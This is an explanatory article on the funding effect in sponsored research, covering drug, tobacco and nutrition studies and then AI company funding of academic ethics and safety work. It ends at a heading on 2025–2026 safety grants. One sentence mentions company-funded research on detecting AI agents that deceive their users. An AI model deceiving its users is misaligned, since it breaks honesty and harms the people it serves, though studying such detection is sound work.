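# The funding effect and industry-sponsored AI safety and policy research

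## What is the funding effect?

The funding effect is the tendency of sponsored research, taken as a body, to favour whoever paid for it. The best-known examples come from drug trials, and researchers have also reported it in work on tobacco, toxic chemicals and nutrition. To detect it, they gather the studies on one subject, group them by funding source, and check whether the sponsored ones favour the sponsor more often. Sheldon Krimsky, who taught environmental policy at Tufts University, popularised the term. Researchers have since raised the same concern about technology. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that the companies behind social media, search engines and AI can shape what scientists learn about their products, because they pay for much of the research and control the data.

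A funding effect is a pattern across a collection of studies, which holds "on a population scale, not on a one-to-one determinative scale", as Krimsky put it in *Study finds conflicts of interest pollute science*, a news article about a 2003 review of financial ties in biomedicine. Hicks (2013), in *The Funding Effect*, cites a set of nutrition articles as an example. Among the intervention studies, none of those with only industry funding reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 37 percent of those with no industry funding. Across all the articles, the odds of a favourable conclusion were 7.61 times as high with full industry funding as with none (95 percent confidence interval 1.27 to 45.73), so the direction of the effect is fairly certain but its size is very uncertain. These figures don't show whether any particular industry-funded article is wrong.

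In *Industry-funded research #4*, the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle (2023) describes industry funding as a systematic problem, replying to critics who call it a personal attack to point out who paid for a study. She writes that she can often guess both the sponsor and the result from a title that links one food product to one disease.

### Where the idea came from

Comparing studies by funder requires knowing who paid for them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 1984, and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* followed in 1985. The first comparisons of drug studies by funder date from about the same time. *Source of funding and outcome of clinical trials* (Davidson, 1986) sorted trials published in five general medical journals in 1984 by whether their acknowledgments stated company support; 37 did and 70 did not.

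This kind of work became common only later. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers have published hundreds of such studies since the mid-1990s, covering many thousands of trials. Medicine suits the method unusually well because most trial reports declare their funding, and trials within one area are often similar enough to pool.

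Lawsuits by American state attorneys general provided another kind of evidence by forcing cigarette companies to hand over internal documents. Krimsky's *Combating the Funding Effect in Science* (2010) describes how public relations specialists placed articles in the medical literature under the names of academics they had contracted, without revealing who had paid. The companies also sponsored studies, literature reviews and conferences through organisations that only looked independent. A 1997 comparison found that scientists who acknowledged tobacco money typically reported that nicotine or smoking improved mental performance, while scientists who acknowledged none were nearly evenly split. The documents could show intent, which a count of studies' conclusions cannot. One objection is that tobacco was a rogue industry and proved nothing about other industries, which Krimsky answers by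 pointing to the drug trials.

Krimsky (2005), in *The Funding Effect in Science and its Implications for the Judiciary*, addressed the courts, and his 2010 article addressed policymakers. His *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research* (2012) examines whether the effect is evidence of bias. It is unclear whether he coined the term. The 2012 abstract says it "was coined" when researchers found that study outcomes tracked funding sources, but does not say who coined it. The 2010 article presents the funding effect as something social scientists had set out to test. Krimsky dates the first comparisons of study outcomes by funding source to the early 1990s in one paper and the mid-1980s in the other. Davidson's study supports the earlier date.

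### Conflict of interest, association and bias

Krimsky uses Dennis Thompson's 1993 definition of a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. By this definition, a scientist who owns shares in the company whose drug she is testing has a conflict of interest even if her results are flawless.

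Scientists have other secondary interests, such as attachment to their theories and a desire for positive results, which are easier to publish. Krimsky accepts this but treats financial interests differently for two reasons. First, a scientist's theoretical loyalties usually show in her published work, where colleagues can allow for them, while financial ties have traditionally been more secret. Second, passion for a hypothesis can't be removed from science, but a commercial stake isn't necessary to do it. A biologist can work at the frontier of stem cell research without a patent on a cell line. Krimsky also cites some empirical support, a study of trials in the *British Medical Journal* in which conclusions favoured the experimental treatment significantly more when authors declared financial interests. Other competing interests had no significant association with the conclusions.

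John Ziman, a physicist who turned to the sociology of science, thought science could stay objective even if individual scientists were no longer disinterested, as long as they kept sharing their results and doubting one another's. But he feared that the public would lose trust in science.

The funding effect is an observed association, and bias is one possible explanation for it. Krimsky uses the word "bias" only for methods or interpretations that, in the consensus view of a discipline, tend to distort the truth of the hypothesis under study. The distortion can be deliberate or unconscious. In *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research*, he calls the funding effect a symptom and warns social scientists not to assume that bias is always or typically the cause. He is more careful here than in his article of two years earlier, where he moved rather quickly from the association to "systemic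 bias".

Hicks sets out two of Krimsky's explanations for the funding effect that don't involve bias. A drug company tests a compound for years before it pays for a clinical trial, and it may drop weak and dangerous candidates along the way, so the drugs that reach its trials could be better than average. Or a company testing a new statin when others already exist may study slightly different outcomes in slightly different patients, for whom the drug really does work better. A correlation between funders and conclusions is as consistent with these explanations as with bias. Medical Xpress (2010) quotes Bourgeois, a researcher on a study of drug trials, who said that the team could not identify which factors explained the association between funding source and positive results.

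### How sponsors can shape a literature without fraud

When bias explains the funding effect, it need not involve faked results. Bravo and Elliott's *Industry-Funded Science and Its Consequences for Reproducibility* sorts the influences by the level at which they work: the single study, the wider literature, or the norms and organisations of science. Detection depends on the level, because a good referee may notice a slanted design but cannot notice a trial that nobody submitted.

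A funder's influence can begin with the choice of research question. Hicks gives the example of research on psychiatric drugs, which presupposes that patients should be treated with a drug rather than psychotherapy. Even if every study in such a programme were sound, the programme would still not compare drugs with therapy.

Study design can also favor a sponsor. In multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, one analysis found that industry-sponsored trials were substantially more likely to compare the new treatment with a placebo, and that placebo controls made a positive result more likely. A drug can beat a placebo and still be worse than the treatment patients already get. The choice of statistical thresholds can favor a sponsor less visibly. A researcher who sets a stricter standard of proof for harms than for benefits can accept evidence of a benefit and reject equally strong evidence of a harm.

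Selective publication happens after a study has produced results. The German company Bayer hired a contract research firm to study Trasylol, a drug used to reduce blood loss during surgery, and did not release a trial that went against its interests. According to Krimsky, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learned of the trial anyway and warned that the drug might raise the risk of death, kidney damage, heart failure and stroke. Delaying publication is more common than never publishing, or at least easier to count. In the study that Medical Xpress covered, 32 percent of industry-funded trials had published results within two years of completion, compared with 54 percent of government-funded trials and 56 percent of trials funded only by nonprofits.

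Funding can also affect how conclusions are worded. People who write reviews and editorials have the most freedom here, because their work is to select and interpret other people's findings. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to systematic reviews on sugar and obesity, where researchers with soda-industry funding are much more likely to report no clear link.

A sponsor can also pay for research into other causes of a harm linked to its product. Coca-Cola has funded extensive work on sedentary living and obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, so it is hard to object to any single study. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Michaels said the aim was to create controversy and confusion. The tobacco industry even produced its own research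 newsletter and sent it to physicians.

### Industrial selection and the anti-arrhythmic drugs

The remaining route doesn't change any individual researcher's choices. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) calls it industrial selection. A company funds researchers whose honest methods already suit it, and the ordinary rewards of science then help those methods spread. The paper's example is a class of heart drugs.

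In the 1970s, cardiologists suspected that irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks and that drugs to suppress those beats should therefore save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the hypothesis in 1979, warned that the drugs sometimes made arrhythmias worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged drugs by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and R. A. Winkle were more enthusiastic, and judged drugs by whether the irregular beats went away. That takes days or weeks to establish, while measuring survival takes years and costs far more.

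Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. The manufacturers convened a conference on how the FDA should evaluate such drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker called measuring deaths "unreasonably expensive", another argued against using Lown's risk grades in research, and Morganroth explained how to analyse heartbeat data. Researchers with other views sat in the audience. During the early 1980s, heartbeat suppression became the default measure, even among researchers with no industry money. The funded researchers published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

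In 1989 a large randomised trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, reported that the antiarrhythmic drugs it tested greatly increased patients' odds of dying. By one estimate, such drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Holman and Bruner argue that conflicts of interest were present but not the main cause. The methods Morganroth recommended in 1986 were much the same as those he had recommended in 1978, before he worked with industry. Holman and Bruner also built a computer model in which money cannot sway people's judgment, to address the suspicion that it must have done so unconsciously.

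In the model, 20 researchers choose between withholding the drug, which has a true success rate of 50 percent, and giving it, which has a true rate of 45 percent. Each round, every researcher runs trials of the option she believes is better, then uses Bayes's rule to update her beliefs on her own data and her neighbours'. The number of trials varies by researcher, at first from 50 to 100 a round. Researchers' methods also differ, so their measured success rates vary around the true ones. For example, a researcher who counts steadier heartbeats will measure a higher success rate for the drug than one who counts survivors. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher. The probability of copying a particular researcher equals her share of all the trials being run.

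The company then adds extra trials for anyone whose method overestimates the drug's success rate by more than a set margin. With a margin of 3 points, that means anyone who sees it succeed more than 48 percent of the time. Suppose 19 researchers remain after a departure, each running 75 trials a round. Each has about a 5 percent chance of training the newcomer. If the company gives one of them 100 extra trials, her chance rises to 175 in 1,525, or about 11 percent. She also shares much more data with her colleagues in the meantime. Over many rounds, her method spreads, even though she never changes her mind.

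In the simulations, even modest industry funding significantly lowered the chance that the community settled on the better option, and more funding lowered it further. The effect depended on disagreement about method, and funding made no difference when every researcher measured success the same way.

A model can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce an effect, but not that it was at work in a particular case. The history is suggestive, but it does not rule out the ordinary kind of influence, since any cardiologist who saw Winkle lose his contracts could have drawn a lesson from it. The history also bears on Ziman's confidence in collective doubt. A trial in which industry-funded researchers had leading roles eventually corrected the science, but this came ten years after Lown's warning, even though dissenters attended the conferences and the FDA oversaw the process.

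Public money does not automatically offset the effect either. Holman and Bruner added to their model an independent agency that funded the most productive researchers. This made the outcome worse, because company money had helped some of them qualify. The agency improved the outcome only if it ignored company-funded trials when it judged productivity. In the anti-arrhythmic case, many of the industry-funded researchers also held grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

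## How strong is the evidence from medicine, and does it show bias?

The evidence from medicine rests mainly on two reviews. The earlier one, *Scope and impact of financial conflicts of interest in biomedical research* (Bekelman, Li and Gross, 2003), draws on 37 studies with original data on financial ties between companies, researchers and universities, selected from 1,664 citations. Eight of these compared study outcomes by sponsor, covering 1,140 original studies in total. In the pooled data, the odds of a pro-industry conclusion were 3.60 times as high with industry sponsorship as without it (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 4.91). A pro-industry conclusion is one that favours the sponsor's product or position, including a finding that a product does no harm. The review also links sponsorship to restrictions on publishing and on sharing data.

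The later review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), is from Cochrane, an international network that appraises medical evidence, and covers 75 papers about drugs and medical devices. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on efficacy (1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

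The review's summary describes the two groups' results for harms as "similar", though "inconclusive" would be a better word. The risk ratio was 1.37, higher than the one for efficacy, but it is based on four papers and its interval runs from 0.64 to 2.93. The reviewers graded the quality of this evidence as very low.

Sponsored studies seemed as well made as the others. They reported satisfactory blinding more often (risk ratio 1.25), and the reviewers found no difference in how studies randomised patients, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. But the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often (risk ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98), which could mislead people who read only the conclusions.

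### Why 3.60 and 1.34 can both be right

The two headline figures are on different scales, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily mean that they conflict or that the effect shrank a great deal in fourteen years. A risk ratio compares the share of trials with an outcome in two groups, while an odds ratio compares the odds, which are the number of trials with the outcome for every trial without it.

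An odds ratio can be much larger than a risk ratio calculated from the same trials. In Davidson's 1986 count of 107 trials, 33 of the 37 with company support favoured the new therapy, as did 43 of the 70 others. Those shares, 89 and 61 percent, give a risk ratio of 1.45. The corresponding odds, 33 to 4 (8.25) and 43 to 27 (1.59), give an odds ratio of 5.2.

The same arithmetic applies to the pooled odds ratio of 3.60. If 61 percent of independent trials favour the new therapy, the odds of a favourable result are 1.59. Multiplying by 3.60 gives odds of about 5.7, so about 85 percent of sponsored trials favour it, a risk ratio of about 1.39. Cochrane's risk ratio of 1.34 would give 82 percent. Reading 3.60 as "3.6 times as likely" would give about 220 percent, which is impossible.

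The agreement depends on the share of independent trials assumed to be favourable. If that share were only 30 percent, an odds ratio of 3.60 would mean 61 percent of sponsored trials were favourable, and the risk ratio would be about 2, well above Cochrane's estimate. Davidson's figure of 61 percent for independent trials is a fair starting point, though, because it comes from clinical trials of the period that Bekelman and colleagues reviewed.

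### Better drugs, weaker rivals or bias

Cochrane's reviewers concluded that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, and inferred an industry bias that the standard checks on study quality cannot explain. This goes further than their data, because companies may well run their trials on better drugs, which the standard checks would not detect either. Companies may also test their drugs against weaker rivals. Each trial can then be accurate while the whole set misleads a doctor choosing between drugs.

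Naci, Dias and Ades (2014) argued in *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings* that to show bias, one would need sponsored trials to differ systematically from comparable trials with other funding, and that existing comparisons had not allowed for differences in drugs, doses and patients. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* (2022) illustrates the problem. It found that 85 percent of industry-funded trials had a positive primary outcome, against 67 percent of the rest. The gap was narrower within each comparator group, at 85 against 71 percent for trials with an active comparator and 89 against 80 percent for those with a placebo or no comparator, and neither difference was statistically significant. Some of the overall gap may therefore come from the choice of comparator, although splitting the trials into smaller groups also makes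 any real difference harder to detect.

The best attempt to hold the drugs constant is Oostrom (2024), *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, which uses double-blind randomised trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics that compared the same pair of drugs under different sponsors. Wyeth, for example, introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and spent the next decade and a half funding trials of it against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor performed better in 12 of the 14 trials funded by Wyeth alone, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

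Three trials are too few to settle much, so Oostrom made the same kind of comparison across all the drug pairs in 509 published trials. For example, when the maker of paroxetine was involved in a trial against placebo, 47 percent of patients on paroxetine responded, compared with 31 percent of those on placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In trials without the maker, the figures were 25 and 23 percent, a gap of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for this pair is the difference between the two gaps, or 14 points. Patients on placebo also did better in the sponsored trials, so the two sets of trials were not identical, but the subtraction removes anything that raised both groups' response rates equally.

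A regression then combines the pairs, with a separate baseline for each drug in each pair, so the estimate comes only from changes in who sponsored the drug. Oostrom counts a drug as sponsored if its manufacturer or marketer funded the trial, had an affiliated author, supplied the data from its website or was named in the authors' declared interests.

On average, a drug appeared 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its own manufacturer was involved. That is about half the average advantage of a drug over the placebo or the weakest drug in its trial, which was 0.35 standard deviations. Sponsored drugs were also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective in their trial, compared with a base rate of 39 percent. The article appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy*, but these figures come from the February 2024 manuscript, which Oostrom had revised after peer review.

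The effect is fairly robust, but its size varies between analyses. It falls to 0.10 when larger trials are given more weight. For antipsychotics alone it is 0.09, which is not distinguishable from zero. It is 0.25 in drug pairs where every trial had industry funding, compared with 0.16 in pairs with at least one unsponsored trial. One would expect this difference if each company's trials favour its own drug.

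Oostrom also found that companies do test more effective drugs and choose weaker competitors, so both innocent explanations are true. A simple comparison of sponsored and unsponsored trials mixes these choices with the effect of sponsorship itself. The 0.17 is the difference that remains when the drugs are the same.

### Missing trials and pre-registration

Oostrom attributes most of the remaining effect to publication bias. When a sponsored drug's relative efficacy was one standard deviation higher, its trial was 15 percentage points more likely to be published. For unsponsored drugs, the difference was 3 percentage points and not statistically significant.

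To estimate how much publication bias matters, Oostrom looked at 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. Her data contained results for only 23 percent of them, so roughly three were missing for each one she had. Publication bias explains about half of the sponsorship effect if three similar trials are missing for each unpublished trial she found, and about 90 percent if three are missing for every trial in her sample. She calls this a back-of-the-envelope exercise, and it assumes that the missing trials resemble the unpublished ones she found.

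Trial design seems to matter less. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair had similar doses, length, enrolment and severity of illness, and Oostrom's central estimate is that such features explain 4 percent of the effect. But the interval around that estimate reaches 45 percent, and the data omit some things a sponsor can vary, such as how closely staff monitor patients.

If funding skews the evidence mainly through which trials get published, the published record would overstate how well Effexor works even if every trial Wyeth published was sound. That would be bias in the literature more than in any particular scientist's work. It would also explain Cochrane's puzzle, because a reviewer who checks the quality of individual studies would find nothing wrong with the published ones and couldn't check the rest.

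Pre-registration ought to help, because it leaves a public record that a trial exists before anyone knows the result. From July 2005, a group of leading medical journals refused to publish new trials unless the researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. Oostrom's estimate of the sponsorship effect fell from 0.22 standard deviations before the change to about 0.07 after it, a statistically significant drop. When she compared registered trials with unregistered ones directly, the estimated effect among the registered trials was almost exactly zero. This second comparison is weaker evidence, because the difference is significant only at the 10 percent level and only 12 percent of the sample had a registration number.

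Over the same period, norms about openness were shifting anyway, and in 2007 the United States passed a law requiring many trials to report their results. Oostrom therefore writes only that pre-registration "may be effective".

Registration also doesn't guarantee that results appear, though companies' record on this is better than their reputation suggests. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025), the guidance that accompanies an international standard for trial protocols, cites a sample of 326 protocols approved in 2012. Industry sponsors had posted results in a registry for 84 percent of their trials, compared with 16 percent for trials sponsored by the investigators themselves. But in older figures on publication within two years of completion, industry was well behind.

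### Studies that found no difference

Some comparisons find no significant funding effect, but the strength of their evidence varies considerably. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Guimarães, Santos and colleagues, 2026) examined 178 hand surgery trials. The primary outcome was favourable in 47 percent of industry-funded trials and 37 percent of unfunded ones, and the conclusions were favourable in 66 and 49 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant, but they correspond to risk ratios of 1.26 and 1.34, almost exactly what Cochrane found. Only 32 of the trials had industry funding, too few to reliably detect an effect of that size, so the review provides little evidence against one.

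The statin study by Naci and colleagues is a much better test. It covers 183 trials of these cholesterol-lowering drugs, 146 of them sponsored by industry. The researchers used network meta-analysis, which combines direct comparisons between drugs with indirect ones. If some trials test drug A against placebo and others test drug B against placebo, the method can estimate how A compares with B. The researchers could therefore account for each drug and dose before testing whether sponsorship made any further difference.

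Naci and colleagues found that industry sponsorship made little or no difference to the results of statin trials. The average change in LDL cholesterol differed by 1.77 mg/dL between industry and other trials, with a 95 percent interval from 11.12 in one direction to 7.66 in the other. Since statins typically lower LDL by tens of mg/dL, this rules out a large effect but not a modest one. Companies also did not rely more on easy comparisons, since 44 percent of their trials used placebo-type controls, compared with 43 percent of the others. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* had earlier suggested that financial conflicts might influence head-to-head trials of statins. Naci and colleagues attribute the earlier discrepancies to real differences between the drugs at different doses.

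One likely reason sponsorship would matter for antidepressants and not for statins is that measuring depression leaves more room for judgment. A psychiatrist or psychologist scores depression by observing the patient, while a laboratory measures LDL cholesterol. Selective publication may also distort the statin results less. Naci and colleagues included only trials with more than 50 people in each group, and if such trials of a statin all have similar results, leaving a few unpublished changes the overall estimate little. Neither study tests these explanations.

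Industry-sponsored studies may draw more favourable conclusions about a drug even when they don't find larger benefits. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that, in animal research, the independent studies reported larger benefits. But the conclusions favoured the drug in 18 of 19 studies with industry sponsorship and 21 of 28 without it, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance (risk ratio 1.26, confidence interval 0.99 to 1.60).

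The choice of outcome also matters in *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017), a study of 509 trials from three leading medical journals. The study calculated how much the new treatment raised patients' odds of a good outcome. The average odds ratio was 1.92 in trials with only for-profit funding and 1.32 in trials with only nonprofit funding. The gap was widest in drug trials with surrogate endpoints, which are indirect measures such as laboratory tests or scans. In those trials, the average was 4.10 with for-profit funding and 1.66 with nonprofit funding. The heartbeat counts in the anti-arrhythmic trials were also surrogate endpoints.

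For drug trials with clinical endpoints, such as death or stroke, the two researchers report no difference between funders. That result looks doubtful, because the odds ratios were 1.55 (interval 1.43 to 1.67) and 1.29 (1.18 to 1.43). The intervals only just touch, and a standard test on those figures would find a significant difference. The study also compares different drugs, so unlike Oostrom's, it can't separate better products from bias.

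### Meat, and how much control a funder has

The association between industry ties and favourable conclusions is much larger in nutrition research than in drug research, but there is less evidence about its cause. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) classified the conclusions of 500 studies on meat and health before checking for ties to the meat industry. Conclusions favoured meat in 54 of the 78 studies with declared ties (69 percent) and in 28 of the 323 with none (9 percent). Ties were unclear in the remaining 99 studies, 23 percent of which had favourable conclusions.

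After adjusting for study design and quality, the researchers report an odds ratio of 16.4 (7.5 to 35.8), which they describe as "16 times more likely", again confusing odds with shares. In the raw counts, a favourable conclusion was eight times as likely. That is still far above any ratio in the drug reviews, but drug trials leave less room for a high one. When 61 percent of independent trials are favourable, the risk ratio cannot exceed 1.63.

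The adjustment did not account for differences in research question. Some of the 500 studies dealt with cancer, others with diabetes or nutrition, and the classification counts a finding of increased nutritional value as favourable. A trade association could therefore get favourable conclusions by paying for sound work on nutrients while independent groups studied cancer. Nobody has compared studies of the same question about meat under different funders, as Oostrom did with drugs, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from bias within the studies and how much from the choice of topic.

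In the SPIRIT guidance, Hróbjartsson and colleagues accept that industry funding is associated with favourable conclusions, citing the Cochrane review, but call the evidence on the size of treatment effects "less certain". They cite a review of eight studies in which treatment effects did not differ significantly, on average, between industry-funded and other trials. Where there was a high risk that the funder had influenced the design, conduct or analysis, however, the odds ratios differed by 12 percent (3 to 19 percent).

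Better data may change the average. *Combining meta-epidemiological study datasets on commercial funding of randomised clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Lundh and colleagues) merged data from earlier studies because those studies were often at risk of confounding and selective reporting. In a preliminary estimate from the project's largest data set, presented at the 2022 Peer Review Congress, the ratio of odds ratios between commercially funded and other trials was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). By the usual convention, this means somewhat larger benefits in the commercially funded trials.

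Hróbjartsson and colleagues say it is debatable whether funding itself matters less than the control that comes with it, and they note that there is no agreed threshold at which a funder's money becomes a problem. Researchers can also receive industry money that doesn't pay for the trial. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite a study of 190 trials in which the odds of a positive result were 3.23 times as high when an author had a financial tie, and 3.57 times as high after adjusting for who funded the trial.

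## How does AI company money reach academic safety, ethics and policy research?

Most drug trial reports declare who paid for the trial, but computer scientists often don't publish their funding sources, so anyone tracing company money has to search CVs, acknowledgments and funders' announcements. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) tried to do this for four computer science departments.

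From the history of the tobacco industry, the brothers took four purposes that funding academics can serve for a company:

- to make the company look socially responsible
- to influence events at universities and the decisions universities make
- to influence which questions individual scientists study
- to find sympathetic academics whom the company can use.

Their evidence for most of these is individual cases. On public image, they point to the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded in 2016 to study AI's effects on society. The human rights group Access Now later left, saying it had not found that the partnership changed its member companies' attitudes. On events, they looked at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of its ethics workshops had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, at a big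 technology company, and the exception featured four heads of AI from big banks.

A former employee in Google's policy department described deliberately using a professor to influence policy. Google had said that its academic collaborations are "not driven by policy influence in any way".

### The audit of computer science faculty

Abdalla and Abdalla counted how many professors had taken money from technology companies, to show how far those companies could influence research questions. They checked whether each of the 267 tenure-track research faculty in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto had ever won a grant or award from any of 14 companies: Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Intel, IBM, Huawei, Samsung, Uber, Alibaba, Element AI and OpenAI.

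The brothers took their information from professors' own websites and CVs. If a CV listed no company award, they recorded "no", although the professor might have left one out. If a website had too little information to judge, they recorded "unknown", as they did for 118 of the 267 professors. They also looked separately at faculty who work on AI and at those who had published at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness between January 2015 and April 2020.

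| Faculty | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, share of known cases | Funded, share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% |
| With an AI ethics paper | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% |

The paper's best-known figure, 58 percent of AI ethics faculty, therefore comes from 19 people out of 33. Abdalla and Abdalla write that this majority "are looking to Big Tech for money", which overstates the result because a single award at any point in a career was enough to count. The figure also excludes 16 people whose funding was unknown. With them included, the share with company funding could be anywhere from 39 to 71 percent of all 49.

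Ethics researchers also don't stand out from their colleagues, since the share among all AI faculty with known funding is 58 percent too. Companies may fund people who work on AI regardless of their views on its ethics, a possibility the brothers mention.

A broader count added funding during graduate study and any past employment, including internships and consulting. By this measure, 32 of the 33 ethics faculty with known histories had a tie, or 65 percent of all 49 ethics faculty. Mohamed Abdalla would meet this definition himself, since he discloses an internship at Google and support from the Vector Institute, a Toronto AI institute that gets about a third of its money from industry.

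The audit measures exposure to company funding. Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare what funded and unfunded professors concluded, so they could not have detected a funding effect. They argue from incentives that companies can influence what these professors work on, because people who need grants will adapt their proposals to suit whoever awards them. They add that this can happen without any intent to manipulate, and that they are not questioning individual researchers' integrity.

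They also caution that the four departments are elite ones, where company funding may be more concentrated than elsewhere.

### Company funding in published papers

Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Their funding data came from the Scopus database, which takes it mainly from acknowledgments. Although the title refers to "Big Tech", they counted any funder that was neither public nor nonprofit as industry, and their list contains 216 companies.

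The share of papers with industry funding rose from 0.6 percent in 1998 to 4 percent in 2016 and 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. Across 2018 to 2022, about 10 percent of papers had industry funding, 51 percent had public or nonprofit funding, and the rest acknowledged no funding. Gnewuch and colleagues suggest that the fall after 2020 may partly reflect companies publishing more of their work outside conferences.

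This 10 percent is compatible with the 52 percent in the faculty audit because a professor who won one Google award in 2010 counts as funded in the audit, while the 10 percent includes only papers that acknowledge company money. Acknowledgments also often leave out computing power, data and access to models, and a paper by a company's own employees may well count as unfunded because they had no grant to acknowledge.

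Industry-funded papers were cited more, with a median of 86 citations compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with no funding. This may be partly because companies produce tools that others use, such as Meta's PyTorch, a machine learning library. Funding type only weakly predicts how often a particular paper is cited, though, with a correlation of 0.133. Funding explains less than 2 percent of the variation in citations by the usual calculation, which squares the correlation. Gnewuch and colleagues instead read the correlation directly as 13.3 percent.

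They also report that 12 percent of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding. This comparison is misleading because the percentages appear to come from dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. The industry-funded group had an h-index of 570, meaning that 570 of its papers had at least 570 citations each. An industry-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while a paper with public or nonprofit funding needed 893.

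The finding on insularity is weaker than the phrase "greater insularity" in the paper's full title suggests. The measure is the share of industry-funded papers' references that go to other industry-funded papers, minus the average share of references to industry-funded papers across all three funding groups. For example, if the share were 12 percent for industry-funded papers and 9 percent for each of the other groups, the average would be 10 percent and the score would be 2 percentage points. The actual score was also about 2 points. Papers with public or nonprofit funding and papers with no funding both favoured their own group more strongly, so industry-funded research was the least insular of the three by this measure.

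The conferences cover all of AI, including computer vision and language processing, so none of this is specific to safety, ethics or policy. Gnewuch and colleagues also did not examine what the papers concluded.

### How far the tobacco comparison holds

Abdalla and Abdalla chose the tobacco comparison partly because the tobacco industry's history is so well documented that they could use it to work out what to look for. They also wanted to use the "negative gut reaction" that tobacco funding provokes, because early readers had assumed that peer review was enough protection. Some academics received the comparison well, but those at one conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial", according to a 2021 profile of Mohamed Abdalla in the New Statesman.

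Tobacco companies began funding health research in the 1950s, when reports linking smoking to cancer were hurting sales. Technology companies similarly began funding AI ethics research in the second half of the 2010s, as public opinion turned against them. Both industries also cited the research as proof of good faith. The tobacco industry's research council boasted in 1986 of nearly 2,600 papers, and Google has publicised its output of more than 200 papers on responsible AI. These similarities don't establish much, because a company that sincerely wanted to fix a problem would also start paying for research when the problem became public, and would probably advertise it.

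The tobacco and technology cases differ mainly in the evidence of intent. The tobacco industry's internal documents show that the people who awarded its grants, often lawyers, refused to fund any proposal that acknowledged nicotine was addictive or smoking was dangerous. Abdalla and Abdalla have no comparable documents for technology companies, and they say explicitly that they are not claiming the companies are trying to influence academics.

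AI companies' safety grants also look quite different from tobacco grants in that much of the work they pay for assumes AI could be dangerous, including research on how to detect AI agents that deceive their users. The equivalent for a tobacco company would have been to fund research on how cigarettes cause cancer.

Companies could still steer research in subtler ways. The tobacco council spent most of its money on research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and much of that research was good. An AI company could similarly favour problems with technical solutions over questions about whether it should release a product. The brothers complain that computer scientists already treat fairness as a purely mathematical problem, which suits the companies. If so, industrial selection could shift research towards technical problems without anyone intending it.

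Two other differences make the AI case harder to judge. Smoking kills identifiable people, while the harms of an algorithm are often disputed, and many people think technology companies have done more good than harm. Critics of AI also depend more on the companies they study. A tobacco researcher could buy cigarettes in a shop, but outside researchers often can't examine an AI system closely unless its owner lets them.

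The closest equivalent to the tobacco documents is a Google plan that leaked in October 2020. According to the New Statesman, Google intended to use "academic allies" to resist the European Commission's plans for more competition in digital advertising. This evidence that Google planned to use academics for lobbying makes its denial harder to accept at face value. But the plan concerned competition policy, not AI safety, and the New Statesman does not report that the allies had received Google money or changed their conclusions. Another leak that year showed that Google had told its own researchers to "strike a positive tone". This is evidence about company employees and perhaps their academic co-authors, but not directly about grant recipients.

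Google has also questioned criticism published by the Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit, because the group had funding from Oracle, a Google rival.

### Grants and pooled funds in 2025 and 2026

The audit ended in 2020 and the citation data in 2022. Since then, AI companies have set up or joined several funds specifically for safety research, and most publish at least some of their terms.

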